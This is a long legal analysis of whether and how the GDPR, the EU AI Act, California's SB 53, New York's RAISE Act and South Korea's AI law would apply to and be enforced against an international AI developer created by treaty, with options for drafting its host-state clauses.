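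Other organizations may find it harder than the EPO to obtain such a decision. All EU members belong to the EPO, and all 39 EPO member states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which makes it easier to justify sharing data with their authorities. The EPO also restricts transfers to other countries. Its President decides which of them offer adequate protection and currently accepts those the Commission has approved, except for the United States under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The UN's members have very different privacy laws. The UN would also have to let the Commission assess its internal rules against an EU standard, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the EU may not regulate it, even indirectly.

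A treaty-created AI developer that wanted training data from European hospitals would face the same assessment. Inviolable archives could help in one respect, because they would also keep national police and intelligence services away from the data. But if the organization's members had a right to copy the data or the models trained on it, the Commission would have to consider what each member might do with personal information from the EU.

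## Whether the EU AI Act covers a treaty-created AI developer

The GDPR's text does not settle whether it covers international organizations, so lawyers still disagree. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, does mention them in its provisions on scope. As with EU laws on machinery or toys, its main duties fall on whoever first supplies a product on the EU market. The Act could therefore apply to a treaty-created AI developer for some of its models but not others.

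The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text on EUR-Lex postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It does not change the definition of a provider, the provision on international organizations or the duties for general-purpose models, so older commentary on these subjects is still useful.

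### How an organization becomes a provider

Under Article 3(3), a provider can be an individual, a legal person such as a company, a public authority, an agency or any "other body". It becomes one by developing a general-purpose model or an AI system, or having someone else do so, and then marketing it or putting the system into service under its own name. An international organization has legal personality, and "other body" would probably cover it anyway. None of the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes international organizations, and a developer that gives its model away for free can still be a provider.

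A model is the trained network itself, while a system is what people actually use, such as a chatbot built around a model. Article 2(1), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, covers an organization that does any of the following:

- It places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the organization is based.
- It places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU, which includes supplying the system for its own use there.
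- It uses an AI system and is established or located in the EU.
- It is based outside the EU, but people in the EU use the output of its AI system.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer becomes a provider by placing an AI model or system on the market, or by putting an AI system into service. An organization that trains a model but never releases or uses it is therefore not a provider. If it runs a chatbot for its own staff in Munich, however, the Act might cover the chatbot.

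The organization would have only a weak argument that its site in Munich is not part of the EU market. Being "located" in the EU is enough for the AI Act to apply to a user of AI systems, and the premises remain German territory whatever law applies inside them. The argument would be even weaker if the organization supplied a company elsewhere in Germany. In its favor, the Commission treats data sent to the European Patent Organisation in Munich as an international transfer under the GDPR.

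A better argument is that a body that governments fund for the public good does nothing commercial, while supplying a model on the market must, by definition, happen "in the course of a commercial activity". According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the Commission's general guide to EU product rules defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Nonprofit bodies can meet this definition, depending on how regularly they supply a product, the product's characteristics and their intentions.

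In 1994, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether EU competition law applied to Eurocontrol, the international organization that coordinates air traffic control in Europe. A German airline had accused Eurocontrol of abusing a dominant position through its charges. The Court held that competition law did not apply because supervising airspace is typically a task for public authorities and not an economic activity. The Court based this on what Eurocontrol did, not on its status as an international organization. If the Court took the same approach to AI, a developer that tested models for governments would have a better case for falling outside the AI Act than one that licensed them to companies.

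### What the clause on international organizations implies

Article 2(4) exempts international organizations when they use AI systems in law-enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided they have adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. For example, if INTERPOL used face recognition to help French police identify a suspect under such an arrangement, the Act would not apply to INTERPOL's use of the system, but the French police would still have to use the result lawfully.

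The exemption is for international organizations "falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1", which implies that some do fall within the scope. If all of them were outside the Act, they would not need an exemption, let alone one that depends on safeguards. The Act therefore appears to cover other organizations, and INTERPOL's other activities, whenever they meet the ordinary conditions. An AI developer could not rely on it for its main work, because the exemption covers the use of systems for police and judicial cooperation, not the supply of models.

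A lawyer for the organization could reply that the wording is only a precaution and does not decide which organizations the Act covers. Article 2(4) also groups international organizations with the public authorities of non-EU countries, which suggests that lawmakers saw these organizations as belonging to a different legal system. Kuner recorded a similar argument about the GDPR, but it is weaker for the AI Act because the Act expressly refers to organizations that fall within its scope.

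The more serious reply is that an exemption in an EU regulation cannot take away immunities that states have granted by treaty, and silence about an immunity does not waive it. If Germany has promised an organization that its premises are inviolable, Article 2(4) does not give an inspector permission to enter. This reply is correct, but it mostly concerns enforcement. To argue that the Act does not apply at all, an organization needs a broader treaty clause, such as the one protecting UN property from legislative action.

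The better reading is therefore that the Act can cover an international organization, but that treaties may limit its enforcement. No court has ruled on this. Founders who want a different result should write it into the treaty.

Making the developer an EU agency would not exempt it from the Act. Recital 23, one of the Act's introductory explanatory statements, confirms that the Act should apply to the EU's own institutions and agencies when they provide or use AI systems.

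### National security and science

The Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. It also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion is a poor fit for a general-purpose developer because, according to recital 24, a system that serves both military and civilian purposes remains within the Act, and a military system comes under the Act if it is used even temporarily for civilian work. The exclusion also mentions only systems, not models. It would be of little use to a developer that adopted CERN's ban on work for military requirements.

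The exclusion for science looks more promising. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models "specifically developed" and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An organization like CERN would naturally describe all its work as serving that purpose. But recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and the Act defines neither.

Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, suggests borrowing a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research more leniently than product development. That law counts research as scientific only if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. A similar test for AI might consider the scale and purpose of the work. A small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive, in order to study deception, would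 probably count as scientific research, but a system that finds ways to make the next commercial model more capable probably would not.

Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful test, because some purely scientific projects, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. A purpose test is also hard to apply to a treaty-created developer. If the developer sells nothing, its research is not obviously "product-oriented", even when it trains a very capable model that could one day become a product.

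The words "specifically" and "sole" are a bigger obstacle. A model that can write code, summarize contracts and design experiments would qualify only if the organization had trained it for science and used it for nothing else. If the personnel department used it to compare job applicants, the organization could no longer claim a sole scientific purpose. A separate model for biology or physics would be more likely to qualify.

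### Research before release

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Training a model is therefore not in itself regulated.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, the European Commission dates the life of a model from the start of its main training run and expects providers to manage serious risks throughout that life. It may even expect them to give notice of a very large model before training is complete.

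The two positions are compatible if the duties depend on the developer's plans. An organization that intends to release a model should prepare for the duties before training begins. One that never supplies the model to anyone is not a provider under the wording of Article 3(3), however long training lasts. Because the organization may change its plans, keeping records from the start is a sensible precaution. A Council that voted to release a model two years after training would need records from the whole period.

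### When internal use counts

The hardest cases involve a finished model that only the organization's own people use. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, makes three points about such models:

1. If providers build their own model into their own AI system and put the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
2. The duties do not apply to a model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
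3. Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

Systemic risk, in the Act, is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, so the third point matters most to a developer of advanced AI. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats that point as a limit on the second, so that the exemption for internal use never covers a model with systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines are less clear. Their list of ways to place a model on the market includes internal use only when it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, and does not mention systemic risk.

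Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but offers two arguments that it does. One is that a "commercial activity" can include using a product in the developer's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the phrase "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

The second argument is better. A model usually needs software that lets it read files, run programs or search databases to be useful, and the model and software together are an AI system. An organization that gives this system to its staff in the EU is putting it into service for its own use. Under recital 97, its model then counts as placed on the market.

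But the last step of this argument depends on a recital, and recitals help interpret an EU law without adding to its articles. Article 2(1) covers models only when someone places them on the market. A court could therefore hold that the Act covers the internal system but that the special duties for general-purpose models do not apply. That would make a large practical difference, since many of the duties for systems apply only to particular uses, such as recruitment.

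California's legislature avoided this problem in Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, as Pistillo notes. The EU did not add a similar provision to these parts of the Act in 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court has not ruled on internal use.

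### The duties for general-purpose models

Once an organization is the provider of a general-purpose model, it has the following duties:

| Duty | Which models |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office | All, with an exception for some open-source models |
| Give companies that build on the model the information they need | All, with the same exception |
| Appoint a representative in the EU if the provider is established elsewhere | All, with the same exception |
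| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All |
| Notify the Commission | Models with systemic risk |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Models with systemic risk |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Models with systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents | Models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | Models with systemic risk |

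The exception for open-source models does not apply to those that carry systemic risk. The developer of an advanced model would therefore still have all of these duties if it published the model's weights, the numbers learned during training.

The Act presumes that a model has the abilities associated with systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would pass this threshold in about 29 days. An organization founded by states to train advanced models would almost certainly exceed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

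The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model does not present systemic risks, but the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers this. The Commission has ruled out in advance the argument that the provider's safeguards have made the model safe. It would treat a treaty-created developer's secure site and cautious staff as a way of meeting the duties, not as a reason to exempt the model.

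These duties would be familiar to an organization like CERN, which already prepares safety files for each installation and reports significant events to its host states. The main difference is that the Commission would receive the documents under EU law, and no agreement like CERN's would require it to consider the organization's needs.

### Three cases

Suppose the developer has its seat in Denmark and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold.

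**The weights never leave the site.** The Act does not apply during training. The exclusion for science may cover the finished model if the organization trained it for studying deception in AI and only researchers doing that work use it. That exclusion is doubtful if staff also use the model to write software, manage contracts and train its successor. Whether the Act covers such internal use is disputed. The organization has all the duties in the table under the Commission's 2024 reading of recital 97, but none of them under a strict reading of Article 2(1), because it has not supplied the model on any market.

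The organization's position is weaker if its internal use of the model affects outsiders, even if the weights stay in a locked building. If it used the model to decide which job applicants to interview, the Commission's guidelines would treat that as affecting people's rights. If it used the model to produce safety assessments that companies rely on, that could be a service to others, and the model could be essential to it.

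If the same organization were in Geneva and used the model only there, the model would have no obvious link with the EU market. But if it built the model into an AI system and sent the system's reports to officials in Paris, the Act's rules for AI systems could apply because the officials would be using the output in the EU.

**Member governments get access.** The developer now lets ministries in its 20 member states use the model online for free. The Commission's guidelines list such remote access as an example of placing a model on the market. The organization can reply that its members are sharing something they jointly own, which is not a commercial activity. This argument is reasonable for occasional access to test the model's safety, but much less convincing if thousands of officials use the model every day in place of a commercial product.

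The argument may not help anyway. If the ministries use a finished chatbot, the organization has put an AI system into service by supplying it directly to its users, and the definition of "putting into service" does not require a commercial activity. Under Recital 97, the Act would then cover the model as well. The organization would have a stronger defense if EU governments used the system exclusively for national security. If only Japan and Canada had access, and nobody used the output in the EU, the organization would probably not be supplying anything in the EU.

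Governments might want copies of the weights instead. If a French ministry released its copy to the public under its own name, it could become a provider, since the definition includes public authorities. A government that retrained the model extensively might also become the provider of the new version. The Commission's rough threshold is retraining that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in this case.

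**A company sells the model in the EU.** A software company licenses the model, builds it into a medical assistant and sells the assistant in Spain. If the company received the model in the EU, the Commission considers the organization the model's provider, so the organization has the duties in the table even if it has never dealt with a Spanish customer. The company may be the provider of the assistant.

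If the company received the model in the United States and brought it to Spain inside its product, the organization is still the provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the organization has excluded both, the company that ignored the exclusion becomes the provider. A license clause can therefore move the duties to a company without immunity, but only if the organization really intends to stay out of the EU market. Its European members would have to accept that their own companies could not use the model.

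Founders who want European companies to have the model could instead sell it through a company that the members set up under national law. If that company had the model developed on its behalf and marketed it under its own name, it would be the provider under the Act. It would not share the organization's immunities unless the members granted it some. However, the Commission judges each arrangement on its facts and might disregard a company that existed only on paper.

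### If the EU joins the founding treaty

A founding treaty could provide that only the organization's internal law applies to its models. Unlike an ordinary immunity clause, such a provision would directly address whether the AI Act applies. Its effect in EU law would depend on who signed the treaty, and no court has ruled on a provision like this.

The clause would be strongest if the EU were a party to the treaty. Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) makes the EU's international agreements binding on its institutions and member states. The Court of Justice has held that such agreements prevail over ordinary EU legislation, which includes the AI Act. The Commission would then have to respect the exclusion, and an EU court would have to interpret the Act consistently with it where possible.

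In *Intertanko* (2008), the Court set out when someone can use an international agreement to challenge an EU law. Among other things, the agreement has to be unconditional and precise enough for a court to apply. Shipping organizations argued that an EU directive on pollution punished careless crews more strictly than two international conventions allowed. The EU was a party to one of them, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the Court refused to test the directive against it because the convention mainly governs relations between states and, the Court found, does not give rights directly to individuals.

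Founders should therefore name the AI Act or describe the excluded rules exactly, and make clear that the organization can rely on the clause itself. A general promise that members will "respect the organization's independence" would be too vague. Copying CERN's immunity clauses would not be enough either, because they do not specify which substantive law applies.

*Kadi* (2008) shows the limit of this protection. The UN Security Council had put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of financing terrorism, and an EU regulation froze his assets. He could not see or contest the evidence. The Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, even though it carried out a Security Council decision. The court held that international obligations cannot override the EU's basic constitutional principles, including fundamental rights.

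Excusing an organization from having to publish a summary of its training content would hardly violate fundamental rights. But if the organization's system wrongly rejected job applicants and the treaty left them with no remedy, a court could question the EU decision that approved the treaty. Independent complaint procedures would reduce this risk, just as they help organizations defend their immunity in employment cases. A link with the UN probably would not solve the problem, because in *Kadi* even obligations under the UN Charter did not protect the EU regulation from review.

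Before the EU joins an international agreement, the Parliament, the Council, the Commission or any member state can ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's own treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the EU cannot join unless the agreement or the EU treaties are changed. In 2011 the Court blocked a planned international patent court in this way because that court would have interpreted EU law outside the EU's judicial system. The founders of a treaty-created AI developer can expect the same objection if they ask an arbitration panel to decide what the AI Act means.

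### If only member states join

Suppose Denmark, France and Germany join the treaty with Japan and Canada, but the EU does not. *Intertanko* would then count against the organization. In that case, all the EU's member states belonged to a convention on pollution from ships, but the EU did not. The Court held that the convention did not bind the EU and refused to use it to review the validity of an EU directive.

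The Court did say that it should take the members' commitments into account when interpreting EU law in the same field. It stressed that every member state was a party, so a treaty with only three of them would carry less weight. A court can also use a treaty this way only where the text of the EU law leaves room for interpretation. A judge might use the treaty to find that sharing a model among members is not a commercial activity, but could hardly use it to exempt a model sold to the public in Spain.

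Under Article 351 TFEU, EU law does not affect rights and obligations from agreements that a member state made with non-EU countries before 1958 or, if later, before it joined the EU. CERN's 1953 Convention is old enough to qualify for its founding members, but it left most immunities to later agreements, so Article 351 gives CERN limited protection. A treaty that Denmark signed now would not qualify, because Denmark joined the EU decades ago.

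A country that hosted the developer before joining the EU could rely on Article 351 only to protect the rights of the treaty's non-EU parties, and it would have to take all appropriate steps to remove any conflict with EU law. In two cases in 2000 about shipping agreements, the Court held that Portugal had to end agreements that it could not bring into line with EU law. In *Kadi*, the Court held that Article 351 cannot justify breaching the EU's basic principles.

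Member states may not be free to promise an exemption from the Act. Article 3(2) TFEU gives the EU exclusive power to conclude international agreements that could affect its common rules or change their scope. A treaty that exempted a major AI developer could have that effect. In *Pringle* (2012), the Court allowed the euro countries to create a rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, by a treaty outside the EU's legal framework, but emphasized that they still had to comply with EU law.

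Denmark could therefore have two incompatible obligations. Japan and Canada could insist on the exemption, while the Commission could insist that Denmark apply the Act. A state cannot normally use its other commitments to excuse breaking a treaty. The founders can avoid this conflict by bringing the EU into the treaty or by leaving the AI Act out of any exemption.

### If the seat is outside the EU

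A seat in Geneva would free the developer from rules that depend on being located in the EU, but the Act would still apply when it supplied models to EU customers, because the Act covers providers wherever they are located. A headquarters agreement with Switzerland would bind Switzerland and the organization, but not the EU. If EU member states joined the organization and granted it immunities at home, as CERN's members do under the 2004 Protocol, those commitments would raise the same problems as any other treaty between member states.

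If no EU country belonged to the organization, it might have no treaty immunity anywhere in the EU. It would then be in much the same position under the Act as an American company and would have to appoint a representative in the EU before placing an advanced model on the market there. The location of the seat matters most for a developer that keeps its models and their output out of Europe. A developer that wants European customers gains much more from having the EU as a party to its treaty than from moving its seat across the Swiss border.

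## How AI laws could be enforced against such a developer

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a developer covered by the Act had its seat in Denmark, and Denmark had promised it the protections that Switzerland gives CERN, the EU would not be a party to that promise.

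Unlike the national regulators who enforce the GDPR, the Commission is an EU institution, and Denmark's promise does not clearly bind it. The Commission can write to the developer, open a case and announce a fine without Danish help. But it has no police or bailiffs, so it needs the Danish authorities to enter the premises by force or seize money, and the headquarters agreement forbids them to do either.

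### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's main powers over models are in the EU AI Act, in *Article 91* (documents), *Article 92* (testing) and *Article 93* (changes to a model or its withdrawal). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds rules on testing, urgent cases and fines.

| Power | What the Commission can require | Effect of CERN-style protections |
|---|---|---|
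| Request for documents | The technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance | The archives are inviolable, so Danish officials cannot seize what the developer withholds |
| Evaluation | Access to the model online, or to its source code, weights or hosting infrastructure | Experts need the developer's consent to work on the site |
| Request for measures | Steps to comply, reduction of a serious systemic risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | No Danish court can order the developer to comply |
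| Interim measures | In urgent cases, keeping a model off the market before a formal case begins | The same, but companies selling products built on the model have no protection |
| Fine | Up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Danish bailiffs cannot collect it |

Refusing a request is itself a ground for a fine. France and Switzerland can also ask CERN to suspend its machines, but they cannot fine it for refusing.

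A model evaluation is probably the hardest demand to meet for a developer that keeps its weights on a guarded site. The AI Office can start one to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the documents are not enough. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request all the access that the developer's employees have. Online access would be easier to grant, since the experts could test the model from Brussels without entering the site or copying the weights.

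The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A site secured against weight theft would normally log everyone who accesses the weights, so the Commission and the developer would have to agree on another safeguard, such as a log that only the Commission can read.

### Inspections of the premises

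None of the powers over models lets officials enter a building against the provider's will. The 2026 amendments created such a power for AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems of this kind, so the Office would normally be responsible for a chatbot that the developer built on its own model.

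According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials may enter the premises of a company or other body responsible for such a system, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help and, where appropriate, call the police. The AI Office can charge the full cost of its work to a developer that has broken the rules. It can also impose fines and periodic penalty payments, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

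If the Director-General refused the inspectors entry, Denmark would have to breach one of two obligations. The AI Act requires the Danish authorities to help the inspectors enter, but the headquarters agreement forbids those authorities to enter without consent. Where Danish law requires a warrant, the judge may check whether the use of force is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Article 75a does not mention immunity. A careful judge would probably refer the conflict to the EU's Court of Justice before authorizing the police to enter.

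The power covers only premises in the EU, so a developer in Geneva would not face such an inspection there. A Danish developer could reduce the risk by supplying its model to other companies and letting them build the chatbots. It would also have to avoid building an assistant for its own staff, which few AI developers would accept.

### What a fine could amount to

Suppose the developer has a budget of €5 billion a year, all from member contributions, and sells nothing. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling for fines but does not define "turnover". The result depends heavily on what the word means:

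- If turnover means sales, the developer has none. Three percent of zero is zero, so the €15 million ceiling applies. That is 0.3% of the budget, or about one day's spending.
- If turnover means all income, the ceiling is 3% of €5 billion, or €150 million. That is about 11 days' spending.
- If the developer also earned €200 million from licenses and only that counted, 3% would be €6 million, so the ceiling would still be €15 million. The percentage makes a difference only above €500 million of turnover.

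The first meaning is closest to ordinary EU usage. The EU's merger regulation, for example, calculates turnover from sales of products and services. The Act's treatment of the EU's own institutions, which are also funded mainly by contributions, supports this meaning too. Article 100 caps their fines at fixed amounts, €1.5 million or €750,000 depending on the breach, without reference to turnover.

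The Commission could reply that fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and that €15 million would hardly deter a body with €5 billion. Its argument would be stronger if members received something for their contributions. If 20 members each paid €250 million in return for access to the model, for example, the payments would look much like subscriptions. Without such an exchange, a court should be reluctant to multiply a maximum penalty by ten on the basis of an undefined word.

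These are maximum amounts, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Under Article 299 TFEU, national authorities enforce the Commission's fines using their own civil procedure. Immunity from execution would therefore protect the developer's bank account in Copenhagen, but not an account in an EU country that had promised no immunity. The Commission has five years to collect a final fine, and each attempt restarts the period, so it could pursue the debt for a long time.

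### Pressure through others

Indirect enforcement is more promising, because most of those who deal with the developer have no immunity. Suppose a Spanish company builds a medical assistant on the developer's model. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, the company will have to show that its product is accurate and safe, which requires knowing how the model behaves. The Act therefore requires the developer to describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. For high-risk systems, the company and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs.

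If the Spanish authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The developer could still refuse to hand anything over, but the company using the model would then face the authority without the evidence it needs, and would probably choose another model. A company left without information can also complain to the Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

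Companies that only resell the developer's finished products also have duties. Before selling a high-risk system, an importer must check that the provider has assessed it and drawn up the technical documentation, so the developer would have to supply proof of both. Importers and distributors also count as "operators" under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, so authorities can demand documents from them directly.

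A developer in Geneva would need an authorized representative in the EU. The representative must check that the developer has met its duties, keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The developer would therefore have to leave its most important compliance documents with a representative such as a law firm in Dublin. Unless Ireland had promised to protect the developer's archives wherever they are, the firm would have no good reason to withhold them.

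Public bodies that use AI have some of the strictest duties. According to the European Commission, a Danish municipality that wanted to use the developer's system to help assess benefit claims would first have to study the effects on people's fundamental rights and notify the national authority of the results. It would also have to tell claimants about the system and be ready to explain decisions based on it. To do this, it would need instructions, known error rates and some account of how the system reaches its results from the developer. The Act also bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that the provider has not registered in the EU's database. The developer would have to register the system or lose its government users, who may be the main reason it exists. A member government can also seek information about the system by raising the matter in the developer's own council.

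The Act gives authorities much less power over cloud and data-center companies. A firm that only rents out servers is not an "operator" under the Act's definition. The Commission can request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but only from the model's provider. If the developer stored its weights with a cloud company in Frankfurt, a German prosecutor with a warrant might still obtain them under ordinary criminal law, depending on what Germany had promised the developer.

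Funders are not operators either, so they can only put pressure on the developer through the conditions they attach to their funding. An EU research grant could require the developer to comply with the AI Act and hand over its evaluation reports. Member states have less freedom to set conditions, because a founding treaty would normally oblige them to pay their contributions.

Regulators could also learn of violations from staff, since people who work with model providers can report them securely through the Commission's whistleblower tool. If the developer dismissed an employee for reporting, the employee would probably have to go to a body such as the ILO tribunal, which would apply the developer's internal law. Unless that law protected whistleblowers, few employees would be likely to take the risk.

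### American and South Korean laws

Most advanced AI companies are American, and two US states now regulate them. California does so through *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), and New York through the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies nationally.

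| Law | Who counts as a developer | Whether an international organization fits | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A "person" who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Unclear, because the law does not define "person" | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same, but with a definition of "person" that covers individuals, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization" | Probably not | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
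| AI Basic Act, South Korea, as enacted | Companies, organizations, individuals and state bodies that develop and supply AI | More easily, because the definition includes public bodies | Up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |

The wording of the New York definition implies that all the bodies it lists are nongovernmental, so it probably does not cover an organization created by governments. The Attorney General could argue that an international organization is still an "association". The law also exempts Empire AI, New York's AI research consortium, by name, which suggests that the legislature thought a body serving the public could otherwise be covered. That exemption would not extend to an international organization.

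Both American thresholds are ten times the EU's. The Danish developer's model from the earlier example, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would come under the EU's strictest rules but under neither state's law.

If the model were larger, enforcement would also depend on the developer's revenue. In both states, the heaviest duties and the penalties in the table apply only to "large" developers, whose gross revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Neither law defines gross revenues. The term covers member contributions somewhat more naturally than "turnover" does, but a developer with no sales could argue that it has no revenue. If that argument succeeded, the developer would still have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, but it would face none of these penalties for failing to do so. New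 York originally defined large developers by computing power, which would have avoided this problem. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature changed the test in 2026 to match California's and reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

California and New York can recover these penalties only if their attorneys general sue. If the United States had joined the founding treaty and granted the developer immunity, that immunity would be federal law and override state law in any court. Otherwise, the developer would have much less protection in California than in Denmark.

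South Korea's fines are too small to deter an organization of this size, but its AI law covers activity abroad that affects Korean users and requires some foreign suppliers to appoint a representative in the country. The Korean authorities could then request documents from that representative, who, like the one in Dublin, would not have immunity.

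## Writing the host-state law clauses for an AI developer

The founders of a treaty-created AI developer can prevent many of these enforcement disputes by specifying in the treaty which national laws apply to it and which officials may check compliance. They could also choose a legal form that carries no immunity. Proposals for such developers cover computing power and voting rights in much more detail than either option.

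### What the proposals say about host-state law

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would give one highly secure facility a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The paper suggests a neutral host country such as Singapore, but does not mention immunities, a headquarters agreement or the host's law.

Under the security plan, researchers would sign secrecy agreements and could go to prison for breaking them. An international organization has no criminal courts, so Singapore or another state would have to prosecute leaks under a criminal law that covers the organization's secrets. If the leak was an official act, the organization would first have to waive the researcher's immunity. Researchers would also promise not to join similar projects after leaving. The organization would probably need a national court to enforce that promise,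 and some places, such as California, refuse to enforce most such clauses.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, looks more closely at legal form. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for research partnerships between public and private members, and rejects an intergovernmental organization like CERN as too slow to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after it was proposed, although EU auditors found that it still had only 36 staff in 2023.

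The blueprint has seven criteria for the legal form, including flexible hiring, private funding and room for non-EU members. None concerns building, safety or labor law at the site. Those laws still need to be addressed if the legal form is a Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC, for example, has the EU's privileges and immunities, so its premises are inviolable too, but EU law binds it directly.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought, includes a draft treaty. It would create an organization modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that once ran the world's communications satellites. The new organization would hire companies to develop AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Half of its computing power would be in the United States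 and half in other founding countries. The draft treaty has no clause on immunity, host-state law or inspections. The most relevant suggestion in the note is that governments could waive environmental restrictions to build power plants faster.

Under this plan, a company in California would train the models under California law, without immunity. The organization would own them, and could become the provider under the EU AI Act if it marketed them under its own name. It would need a separate agreement with each country that hosted one of its data centers. The drafters could have used the original Intelsat as a model. Its 1971 treaty had an article on privileges and immunities and provided for a headquarters agreement with the United States.

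Other plans leave the choice of legal form open. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. The two differ in legal status, since Airbus is a company without the immunity that CERN has as an international organization.

The newest plan is the European Future AI Initiative, which seven EU countries and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the initiative's lab will be nonprofit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The lab is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up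 with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

"Nonprofit" and "public-private" describe the lab's purpose and funding but do not determine its legal form. The lab is unlikely to get immunities like CERN's in the half a year or so it has. ITER's headquarters agreement took effect about 17 months after the members signed the founding treaty. A national company or foundation would be much quicker to set up.

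### Legal forms without immunity

States can run a laboratory together without giving it any immunity. The Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research center in Grenoble, is a company under French law that France and Germany set up through a convention in 1967. The European XFEL combines a 2009 convention with a German limited-liability company. In both conventions, the governments promise money and agree on how to run the project. Research bodies from the member countries hold shares in the companies.

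National law applies to such a company as it does to any other, so nobody has to work out what happens when the company has no rule of its own. The Institut Laue-Langevin's reactor is a basic nuclear installation, so ASNR can inspect it without a special protocol. The institute's employees can use the French labor courts.

The founders give up their protection against the host, so the other members cannot veto a tax increase or a stricter safety rule passed by the host's parliament. For an AI developer, the main worry would be that police with a warrant could copy the model's weights. The convention can reduce this risk by having the host promise to tell the other members before any seizure and to use the copy only in the case at hand. That promise would bind the host as a state, but a judge might still need a national law to apply it.

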